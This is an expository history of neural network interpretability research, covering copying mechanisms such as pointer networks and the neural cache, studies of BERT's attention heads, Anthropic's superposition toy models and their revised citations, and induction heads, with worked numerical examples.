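Attention offers a more direct way to copy. Recurrent translation models of the mid-2010s already used it to mix information from the input words, much as a transformer's attention heads do. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) instead used the attention weights as output probabilities, so the network selects its output from the input. They got the idea from inspecting a network with ordinary attention, whose weights already pointed to the right answer. They tested the pointer network on geometric tasks. On the task of identifying which of 50 points form the outer boundary of the set, it was exactly right 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent for ordinary attention and 1.9 percent for an LSTM without attention.

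*Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar idea to text. Its model, CopyNet, has an encoder that reads a source text and a decoder that writes an output, such as a summary. Each output word can come from a fixed vocabulary or from the source, and a single probability distribution covers both options.

CopyNet also has a step called selective read. After the decoder writes a word that occurs in the source, it retrieves the encoder's hidden state for that word. This state also carries information about the word's position, and Gu and colleagues hypothesised that it leads the decoder to copy the word that follows it in the source. To copy a full name, the decoder would write "Elena", locate it in the source and then write the next word, "Marsh".

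They admitted that this was hard to verify directly. As indirect evidence, they noted that CopyNet can copy long stretches of words outside its vocabulary, where it has no meaning to guide it. They also tested it on artificial rules, one of which required reproducing a random string of up to 15 symbols twice at the right places in the output. CopyNet got 98.3 percent of these outputs exactly right, compared with 22.3 percent for ordinary attention.

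### Pointer sentinels and the neural cache

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) added a pointer to an LSTM language model. The pointer can point to any of the last 100 words, and the model combines its output with the LSTM's ordinary prediction using the mixing formula above. The pointer can also point to an artificial extra position, called the sentinel. The attention that falls on the sentinel becomes the share g, so g is not fixed.

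Suppose that the last word was "Elena" and that the LSTM alone gives the rare name "Marsh" a probability of 0.0001. The pointer puts 0.30 and 0.12 of its attention on two earlier occurrences of "Marsh", 0.18 on other words and 0.40 on the sentinel. So g = 0.40, and "Marsh" has (0.30 + 0.12) / 0.60 = 0.70 of the remaining attention:

p(Marsh) = 0.40 × 0.0001 + 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.42

The mixture raises the probability of a name from 1 in 10,000 to almost one half. A word that doesn't occur in the last 100 words always becomes less likely. If the LSTM gave it a probability of 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02.

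Researchers usually measure a language model's quality by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the pointer reduced perplexity from 80.6 to 70.9, with the largest gains on rare words. In one example from Merity and colleagues, the model had to predict the word after "gen.", and the pointer retrieved "douglas" from "gen. douglas", 97 words earlier. The correct name was "noriega", but the attempt has the A B ... A form.

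The neural cache that Grave and colleagues proposed later the same year needs no training, and engineers can attach it to a finished model. For each position i in the recent text, it stores the model's hidden state h_i, which summarises the text up to that point, together with the word that came next. To make a prediction, it compares the current hidden state h_t with the stored ones:

p_copy(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ h_t · h_i), summed over all earlier positions i where the next word was w

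The more an earlier context resembles the current one, the more probable the word that followed it becomes. The number θ controls how much the resemblance matters. If θ is 0, the resemblance has no effect, and the formula reduces to the word counts of Kuhn and de Mori.

The cache is the closest of the built-in mechanisms to the induction rule, because it predicts what came after a match rather than the match itself. Unlike an induction head, it sits outside the network, and its one-step offset is built into how it stores entries. It also compares summaries of the whole preceding text, while an induction head in its simplest form looks for one matching token.

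On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a cache of 2,000 words reduced perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9. Grave and colleagues also used LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. Perplexity fell from 4,088 to 138 on a set where over 83 percent of passages contained the missing word, but rose from 94 to 129 on a control set where 14 percent did. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) later extended the cache to millions of stored states.

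The pointer sentinel and the neural cache were discovered at nearly the same time. Grave and colleagues described Merity's pointer as the same mechanism, reached independently, and explained how their cache differed. They also credited Kuhn's 1988 cache.

### What an LSTM copies without help

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, asked how well an LSTM copies without any such addition. They trained a standard LSTM, then shortened, shuffled, deleted or replaced parts of the earlier text at test time to see how much worse its predictions became. The model used about 150 words of context on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. Shuffling the text beyond the most recent 50 words made no difference, but replacing it with random text did. The LSTM apparently retained the rough topic of distant text but not its word order.

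To study copying, they separated words that had already occurred within the last 50 words from words that had occurred only further back. They then deleted either every earlier occurrence of the word or all text beyond the last 50 words. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity rose as follows:

| Earlier occurrence of the word to predict | After deleting its earlier occurrences | After deleting all text beyond 50 words |
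|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 words | Almost 9% | About 3.5% |
| Only further back | 2% | 12% |

The LSTM copied nearby words but predicted distant ones mostly from the general topic, which explains why a neural cache helped more with distant words. Removing the cache raised perplexity for words that had occurred only further back by 28 percent on the Penn Treebank and 53 percent on WikiText-2, compared with 22 and 32 percent for nearby words. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not occurred before, which were about 36 percent of the words in the Penn Treebank and 20 percent in WikiText-2.

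Khandelwal and colleagues changed the input and measured the effect, so their evidence is causal, but it doesn't identify the part of the network that does the copying. It also doesn't test the induction rule, because they deleted the repeated word B, not the A before it. An LSTM that raises the probability of every recent word could produce the same results as one that predicts the word that followed A.

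### The 2019 catalogues of attention heads

Transformers made such parts easier to look for, because each attention head has its own attention weights, which researchers can read off for any text. In 2019, three teams catalogued what different heads attend to.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied a 144-head version of BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. On 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, four heads gave more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. The attention of other heads matched grammatical relations. One such head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance.

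Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing. It picked out a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a simple rule that looks for the same main word. Like an induction head, it connects a word to a related one earlier in the text, but it attends to the earlier mention itself rather than the word after it.

Like ordinary probing, this evidence was correlational, though Clark and colleagues checked in one case whether attention affects the model's output. Many heads gave most of their attention to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an attention weight would alter the output, and found that from the fifth layer on, attention to the separator had almost no effect. They suggested that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply.

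Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also removed heads. They trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German or French and examined the 48 encoder heads. They called a head positional if its highest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice, that position was the previous or next token. Other heads followed grammatical relations, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

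Voita and colleagues then gave each head an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, which favored shutting off the least useful heads. In the English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points from the full model's 29.6. The positional and grammatical heads were the last to be shut off. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore class this study as causal and Clark's as correlational.

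The pruning results need some qualification, because the model kept learning while it lost heads, and some positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. Voita and colleagues also pruned the heads through which the decoder reads its own earlier output, the part of the system most like a language model, but they assigned roles only to heads in the encoder, which reads the whole source sentence at once.

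*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined BERT after further training on particular tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into five patterns. One, the diagonal pattern, is attention to the previous or next token. They cited a blog post for earlier observations of such patterns, so informal publications played a part in NLP interpretability too.

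They also disabled heads one at a time by making each spread its attention evenly over all tokens. In every task, disabling some heads improved performance, by up to 1.2 percentage points. Two heads had attention that seemed to follow semantic relations, but disabling either of them didn't reduce accuracy. This shows why an attention pattern alone is weak evidence of what a head does for the model.

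Kovaleva and colleagues reported a result closer to copying. By disabling heads, they showed that two models trained for different sentence-comparison tasks depended on the same two heads. In these heads' attention maps, they found high weights on words that appeared in both sentences, and they inferred that the models were comparing the sentences word by word. This explanation came from inspecting the maps rather than from disabling the heads.

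Some later researchers apply the newer label "mechanistic interpretability" to this work. For example, *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites Clark's findings under that label.

### Which parts of the induction mechanism were known by 2019

A standard induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it. The table lists what the papers above had established about each part of this mechanism. "No" means none of them describes that part.

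| Part | Described by 2019? | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| A recently used word is more likely to appear again | Yes | Kuhn and de Mori built it in; Khandelwal and colleagues measured it in a trained LSTM |
| The rule "find an earlier match, then predict what followed" | Yes, in models with special copying or memory components | Graves and colleagues; Gu and colleagues, as a hypothesis; Grave and colleagues |
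| Heads that attend to the previous token | Yes, in BERT and translation encoders | Clark and colleagues; Voita and colleagues; Kovaleva and colleagues |
| Heads that connect a word to another occurrence of it | Partly, in BERT | Kovaleva and colleagues; Clark and colleagues, for mentions of the same thing |
| A head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence | No | The neural cache does this outside the network |
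| A head that finds this token using what an earlier head recorded | No | None |
| An ordinary transformer that learns the whole rule just by predicting the next word | No | LSTMs learn to copy nearby words |

Clark and colleagues considered whether some heads gather information about a whole passage at the separator token for other heads to read, but concluded that this was unlikely. All three teams reported heads that attend to the previous token, but none proposed that a later head might use those heads' output to find a repeated sequence. Saphra and Wiegreffe likewise see the advance made by the work on induction heads as explaining how pairs of heads interact, after earlier studies had characterised individual heads.

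## 2017 to 2023: Superposition in the circuits papers and the references added later

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks on features of controlled sparsity to see when superposition begins, an experiment that the earlier research lacked. The team, mostly from Anthropic, published the paper that September and later rewrote the section on related work, so the credits on the web page today differ from those that the paper's first critics saw.

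### From polysemantic neurons to a hypothesis

The idea grew out of a puzzle in computer vision. In 2017 Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in *Distill*, an article on generating images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. For some neurons the images showed unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues cite the article for the existence of these polysemantic neurons. The article cited the 2013 report by Szegedy's group as an earlier warning about single neurons.

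*Zoom In* offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons in 2020. Olah and colleagues followed the connections of a car-detecting neuron into the next layer, where it fed many polysemantic neurons, including some that seemed to be dog detectors. They suggested that this arrangement, which they called superposition, lets the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs rarely occupy the same part of an image, so later layers can usually distinguish between them. *Zoom In* also noted that research on disentanglement dealt with a similar problem.

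Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) applied the idea of superposition to language models. Many neurons in these models looked interpretable at their strongest activations but also responded more weakly to other things. Superposition would explain such neurons, but it was still a guess. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so nobody could check whether they outnumbered the neurons.

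### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues got round this by inventing the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature by definition. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m hidden dimensions and then restore them:

h = W x

x' = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)

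W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Column W_i is the direction in which the network represents feature i. The vector b adds a learned constant, the bias, to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps W_i · W_j between pairs of directions, and measure how much one feature interferes with another.

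Training minimises a weighted squared error, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts. In a real network, some features help with the task much more than others, and Elhage and colleagues wanted the toy version to share this property.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the features point in opposite directions. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU changes −0.8 to 0, so the network restores both features exactly. The same happens if only the second is active. If they are active together, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network returns (0.3, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.5).

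Whether sharing lowers the loss depends on how often both features are active at once. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S and both have importance 1, the average loss from sharing is p²/3. If the network instead gives the dimension to one feature and always outputs the other's average value, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, about 57 percent. If the second feature has an importance of only 0.1, the threshold drops to 16 percent.

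Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. To explain why, Elhage and colleagues adapted an analysis of linear networks by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli. (McClelland was also a co-author of the 1986 chapter on distributed representations.) In a linear network the loss is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions always increases the right-hand sum by at least as much as it reduces the left-hand sum. The ReLU changes this by setting negative outputs to zero, so a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove the error from small positive overlaps.

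### What happens as features become sparser

The paper's main example has five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained the network at different levels of sparsity, with these results:

| Sparsity S | Chance that two or more features are active at once | What the network stores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | The two most important features, at right angles |
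| 0.8 | 26% | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 0.9 | 8% | All five, as the corners of a pentagon |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31 and the others −0.81. When one feature has the value 1, the ReLU sets the negative values of the two non-neighbouring features to zero, but the two neighbours each receive 0.31. The trained network reduces this interference with a small negative bias, and lengthens the directions slightly to offset the bias's effect on the active feature. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, behaved similarly.

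The changes looked abrupt, so the team returned to two features in one dimension and varied both the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The team compared this to a phase change, like water freezing, and confirmed by calculation that the best arrangement switches where the loss curves of two alternatives cross.

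A network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions settled into stranger patterns. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues defined the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. Many features clustered at particular fractions, such as 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The team thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and partly peculiar to the toy model.

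Rotating the hidden vector in these networks changes nothing, so nothing favors lining features up with individual neurons. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer removes this freedom. With ten features and five such neurons, every stored feature had its own neuron as long as features were active at least half the time. When features were active 4 percent of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and each neuron served several features. Between those levels, the same network contained both single-feature neurons and neurons that served several features. The circuits researchers had seen this mix in vision models, and the toy model gives a reason for it.

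Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the work from a draft, using their own code. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found an arrangement the team had missed. When both features are important and often active, they can point in the same direction, so the network can't distinguish them. This result qualifies the phase diagram but doesn't affect the finding that sparse features share dimensions.

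### Computing absolute values

Storing a feature is less useful to a network than computing with it. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network to output the absolute value of every feature, with inputs now between −1 and 1:

h = ReLU(W₁ x)

y' = ReLU(W₂ h + b)

A pair of neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, exact pairs would cover only the 20 most important features. When features were active at least 30 percent of the time, each neuron still served a single feature. At 1 percent, some neurons served one feature and others served many, and at 0.1 percent all of them were highly polysemantic. The network was then approximating the absolute values of more features than its neurons could compute exactly.

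One technique the network learned is to share a neuron unevenly between two features. For example, a neuron might take in feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and send its activation to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If feature 2 is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to feature 2's output and an unwanted ¼ to feature 1's. If feature 1 is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to feature 1's output and an unwanted 4 to feature 2's. This concentrates nearly all the interference in feature 2's output, where a second neuron cancels it by pushing the value far below zero, which the final ReLU turns into 0.

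Elhage and colleagues called this computation in superposition. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) had already used a similar phrase in a review of vector symbolic architectures, the family of models by Plate, Kanerva and others that add and bind long random vectors. They identified "computing in superposition" as the distinguishing feature of these models. Designers choose the vectors and operations in those systems, whereas training produced the toy network's weights.

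### The limit from compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long vector from a short one when most of its entries are zero. David Donoho's 2006 paper of that name is a standard reference. If at most k of n entries are nonzero, recovery in various standard settings requires

m = Ω(k log(n/k))

dimensions, which means that m must be at least some constant times k log(n/k). A minimum number of dimensions for a given number of features is also a maximum number of features for a given number of dimensions, so the bound limits superposition.

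If 100 of a million possible features are active at once, the formula gives 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 921 dimensions, using natural logarithms and a constant of 1. Doubling the possible features to two million adds only about 70 dimensions. The number of possible features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if the number of active features stays fixed.

In the toy model it doesn't stay fixed. Each feature is active with probability 1 − S, so more features also mean more active ones, about (1 − S)n. The bound becomes m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)), which is proportional to n. For a million features, again with a constant of 1:

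| Sparsity S | Features active on average | Dimensions | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 230,000 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 46,000 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,900 | 145 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 920 | 1,086 |

The true constant is unknown, so the table shows only how the limit scales. To apply the bound, Elhage and colleagues also had to assume that the network restores every input closely and that W has the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that W preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. A toy network that ignores its less important features satisfies neither condition for those features.

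The team knew this literature well. Before publication, they discussed their results with Piotr Indyk, who helped prove the lower bound they used, and they explained how their problem differs from the classical one. For example, compressed sensing uses powerful optimisation methods to recover the vector, while the toy model has a single layer.

### From the toy model to real networks

Elhage and colleagues said explicitly that they had demonstrated superposition only in certain toy models. Their best evidence that it also happens in real networks was that the toy model reproduces known facts about polysemantic neurons. For instance, polysemantic neurons in one large vision model are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer.

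That evidence is indirect, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network uses the fact that xy is proportional to (x + y)² − (x − y)². Someone who tests x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both, even though the network has only two features for its four neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic because training stopped at an untidy solution, or because one neuron represents two features that usually occur together. The post's author still thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models.

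The same post criticises the toy model's treatment of interference. The loss penalises every positive error, however small, while a real network can presumably learn to ignore small ones. As evidence, the author cites a 2024 Google DeepMind result in which sparse autoencoders that round small activations to zero worked better than the standard kind, though this interpretation of the result is the author's rather than DeepMind's.

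### What the first version cited

In the introduction to the September 2022 version, Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and that earlier interpretability papers had "speculated about it". They related it to compressed sensing and to distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning. For distributed codes, they cited Thorpe and the 2013 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. They cited Olshausen and Field for the assumption that natural features are sparse, and Plate in a footnote on the binding problem, which they set aside.

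*Toy Models of Superposition* cited two interpretability papers for the speculation, *Zoom In* and *Softmax Linear Units*, both from its authors' own circle. Its related work section described "two separate origins" of superposition in neural networks. One was their own hypothesis, which they traced from polysemantic neurons to *Zoom In*. The other was *Superposition of many models into one*, a 2019 paper by Brian Cheung and colleagues.

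Cheung and colleagues worked on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. They stored several models in a single set of parameters in a way that let them recover each one. Elhage and colleagues called this "model level" superposition and described it as closely related to their own "feature level" kind, in which a network superimposes features in its activations.

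The version's 57 references do not include Arora and colleagues' 2016 paper on word senses, the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues, Smolensky's work on tensor products, or the work on sparse word vectors by Murphy, Faruqui and Subramanian. But the team had read some of the research on word embeddings, since they cited Mikolov's analogies and a paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that complicates them.

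Elhage and colleagues described finding features in a trained network as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", and warned that it would be a huge engineering challenge for large language models. Their most consequential omission was not citing anyone who had already tried sparse coding on learned vectors, such as Arora and colleagues.

The first version covered disentanglement better, with several paragraphs in which the team suggested that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is difficult. Stephen Casper's later charge about "entanglement", the opposite of disentanglement, therefore can't rest on a complete absence of citations in this paper.

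### What the authors added

On the current web page, Elhage and colleagues give the history in a different order, citing Arora and colleagues for the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. They add that Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding vectors, and describe the research on polysemantic neurons as a parallel development that "eventually became" the superposition hypothesis. They still include Cheung's paper, but describe its idea as separate and slightly different.

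| Topic | Version of September 2022 | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the idea | The circuits researchers' own hypothesis, and separately Cheung and colleagues | Arora and colleagues, then Goh; polysemantic neurons in parallel; Cheung and colleagues separately |
| Finding features by sparse coding | A standard problem, with no earlier attempts on networks cited | A section on the method's history, with earlier attempts cited |
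| Sparse word embeddings | Not mentioned | Cited as similar to one way of removing superposition |
| Vector symbolic architectures | Not mentioned | In a list of connections suggested by readers |
| "Unambiguously demonstrated" before? | Not to the authors' knowledge | Not to the authors' knowledge |

The reference to Goh makes the original omission more puzzling. Gabriel Goh, who had worked with Arora's idea, co-authored *Zoom In* and is thanked in the first version for detailed feedback. The missing work therefore wasn't confined to a distant field, though this doesn't show that the lead authors knew about it and chose to leave it out. A colleague who comments on a draft won't necessarily think of every precedent.

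The new section on sparse coding explains that neuroscientists, computer scientists and mathematicians use different names for the method. It refers readers to a textbook by Michael Elad and cites the classic algorithms, including Olshausen and Field's. It also describes a follow-up by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who generated artificial data from known features and recovered those features almost exactly with a sparse autoencoder. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

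A further new section, "Additional Connections", contains three suggestions from readers. In *Toy Models of Superposition* as it now stands, they are:

- Vector symbolic architectures, also known as hyperdimensional computing. The authors now consider many of the core ideas about nearly orthogonal vectors "closely related" to their own.
- Frames, a generalisation of the mathematical idea of a basis. The triangle that the toy model sometimes learns is already known as the Mercedes-Benz frame.
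- The large body of other research on encoding sparse vectors in fewer dimensions, beyond compressed sensing and sparse coding.

The authors add that they don't understand this work deeply enough to review it in detail. Other researchers have since followed up the link to vector symbolic architectures. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues report experiments indicating that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, adds and binds nearly orthogonal vectors in a similar way.

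In a comment on the current page, Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out another precedent: the fraction D_i is roughly the same as the leverage score, an established quantity in numerical linear algebra, when the directions are well spread out. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, which explains why the fractions tend to add up to the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had noticed this pattern only empirically, and knowing the older concept would have let them explain it.

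In its acknowledgements, "Toy Models of Superposition" thanks Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan "for referring us to valuable related work we originally missed". The page gives its original date, 14 September 2022, but no dates for the changes. The text on sparse coding must be later than Sharkey's report of December 2022. It probably predates October 2023, when Anthropic published results with sparse autoencoders on a language model, because it still describes such work as very preliminary. Anyone who checks an early accusation against today's page could wrongly conclude that the critics had overlooked the reference to Arora.

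### Composition and superposition

In May 2023 Olah returned to the connectionist literature in an informal note. People often asked how superposition related to distributed representations, and Olah answered that the older term covers two different strategies. In composition, a network represents an object by combining independent features, such as a colour and a shape. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has neurons. Thorpe's eight-neuron code for 16 coloured shapes uses composition, and the four-neuron code for the same shapes uses superposition.

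Olah gave a counting argument for why the strategies compete. A group of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations to tell apart, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent about 2ᵐ features, though reading them out takes a nonlinear step.

With 20 neurons, for example, there are 1,048,576 states. That is enough for 20 features in any combination, 184 features if at most three occur together, 1,447 if at most two do, and more than a million if no two ever do. These counts are only upper limits, since a code with enough states may still be hard for the next layer to read, but they show how quickly the limit falls as more features occur together.

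A distributed code therefore can't fully provide the benefits of both composition and superposition, although people sometimes credit it with both. Composition lets a network apply what it has learned about red things to a new red object, while superposition makes room for more features. A code can mix the two when few features are active at a time, and Olah interpreted Thorpe's intermediate code as such a mixture.

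Olah disclaimed any novelty, wrote that earlier researchers had quite possibly made the same observation, and asked readers for references. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, from the same group, had already used Thorpe's shapes to separate "decomposability" from superposition. Olah's note added the counting argument and the claim that the two conflict.

Van Gelder's earlier definition of distribution, which requires only that different items share resources, covers both of Olah's strategies. A "red" neuron that helps to represent four different objects is a shared resource, and so is a neuron that serves unrelated features. The definition also covers a case that Olah set aside as trivial, in which the features merely don't line up with the neurons. Van Gelder's critics came closer to Olah's point with their example of semantic networks, which shows that sharing through composition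 isn't unique to neural networks.

Hinton and colleagues had already recognized the conflict in 1986, when they warned about the limits of coarse coding, but they didn't present it as a choice between two meanings of "distributed". Olah's distinction is therefore best seen as a clearer arrangement of known facts, which is roughly how he offered it.

### What was new

The general idea of superposition was not new in 2022. Connectionists had shown in theory that a layer can hold more sparse items than it has units, and Arora and colleagues had applied the idea to vectors learned from text. *Zoom In* comes close to a rediscovery in the strict sense, if its authors' later account is right that they arrived at the hypothesis in parallel. Even so, they applied it to neurons in a deep network, where it had to explain why some neurons are polysemantic and others aren't, a difference that word vectors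 don't show.

*Toy Models of Superposition* makes a narrower claim of novelty, that its authors weren't aware of anyone having "unambiguously demonstrated" superposition of features in a neural network. Arora's test with artificial words is the most serious challenge to this, because those researchers also knew the right answer in advance. But the test confirms only that two vectors add up, which is superposition in the connectionists' sense. It doesn't establish how many independent features the table of vectors contains, or whether a network can read them out separately. In the toy model, the number of features is known and the network has to recover them, so the claim holds on the evidence of these papers.

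The account of when superposition occurs is also largely new, though it has more forerunners. Hinton and colleagues knew that sparsity matters, and compressed sensing provides exact limits. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had trained networks in which units became selective when several words had to be active together, much as neurons in the toy models specialise when features often coincide. Elhage and colleagues added control over both sparsity and importance in the same trained network, a map of the outcomes, and an explanation, based on the loss, of why the outcome changes where it does.

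Of the four kinds of charge, only the missing citation clearly applies, and the authors have conceded it. The paper's own wording contradicts the charge of false novelty. The charge of renaming fits at most partly, because the group gave a narrower meaning to a word already in use. None of the omitted work undermines the reliability of the experiments, which other laboratories reproduced. The omission mattered more for later work, because readers of the first version learned that sparse coding might recover features from a language model, but not that NLP researchers had been using it for years to find interpretable directions in word vectors.

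## 2021 to 2022: Induction heads and what they added

None of the studies up to 2019 had shown an ordinary transformer learning by itself to find an earlier match for the current text and predict that what followed it would come next. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues explained how small transformers do this with a pair of attention heads. They called the second head an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning.

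### What a single head can do

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, typically with 12 heads per layer. Leaving out the MLPs let them write each route from the input to the prediction as a product of a few matrices.

To set the weight A_ij that token i gives to token j, a head computes a query from token i and a key from token j, and multiplies the two to get a score:

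s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues called the score calculation the query-key (QK) circuit. The output-value (OV) circuit, the product W_O W_V, determines how a token affects the prediction once the head attends to it.

In a one-layer model, both circuits amount to large tables with one entry for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are often easy to interpret. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and made those tokens more likely. This is close to the old cache models, with a filter for plausibility.

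These heads also make characteristic mistakes. If a head raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because separate parts of the head determine where it reads and what it writes.

A one-layer model can't follow the full induction rule. The attention score depends only on the two tokens being compared and their positions, and nothing in the vector for "Marsh" indicates that "Elena" came before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

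### The circuit in numbers

In this example, the text is "Elena Marsh said Elena", and its three distinct words are the whole vocabulary. Each token has a vector of six numbers. The first three identify the word, and the last three start at zero.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one step back and copies the identity of the word it finds there into the last three numbers:

| Position | Word | First three numbers: the word itself | Last three numbers: the word before it |
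|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elena | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Marsh | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | said | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | Elena | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

In the second layer, the induction head multiplies the first three numbers of the current word by 4 to form its query, and uses the last three numbers at each position as keys. At position 4, the query is (4, 0, 0). The score is 4 at position 2, where the preceding word was "Elena", and 0 at the other three positions. The softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95.

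The OV circuit then copies the identity of the word at each position, in proportion to that position's weight. Suppose it multiplies each weight by 5 and adds the result to the model's score for that word as the next word. "Marsh" gains 4.74, "Elena" 0.17 and "said" 0.09. If the three words were equally likely before, a final softmax gives "Marsh" a probability of 98 percent.

Without the previous-token head, all the keys are zero. The induction head still copies, but from the wrong places, because it spreads its attention evenly. "Elena" occurs twice in the text and gets 64 percent, while "Marsh" gets only 18.

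The match depends only on what came before "Marsh", so the circuit can repeat combinations that never occurred in training. In a real model, the two kinds of information occupy different directions in a vector with hundreds of dimensions, rather than separate sets of numbers.

### How two heads compose

Elhage and colleagues called this arrangement K-composition, because the output of the first head enters the key of the second. If e_i is the initial vector of token i, and W_O′ and W_V′ belong to the previous-token head, the important part of the score is

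(W_Q e_i) · (W_K W_O′ W_V′ e_(j−1))

This compares the current token with the token before position j. Heads can also compose through the query or the value. Composition through the value changes what information a head moves rather than where it reads.

In one of several checks on their explanation, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that it could not rely on ordinary word statistics. The induction heads still attended to an earlier copy of the token that would come next.

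They also examined the matrices directly. A matrix that copies should map many combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves, so its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. The same applies to a matrix that matches identical tokens. All the induction heads scored very high on both measures. This was strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own scores.

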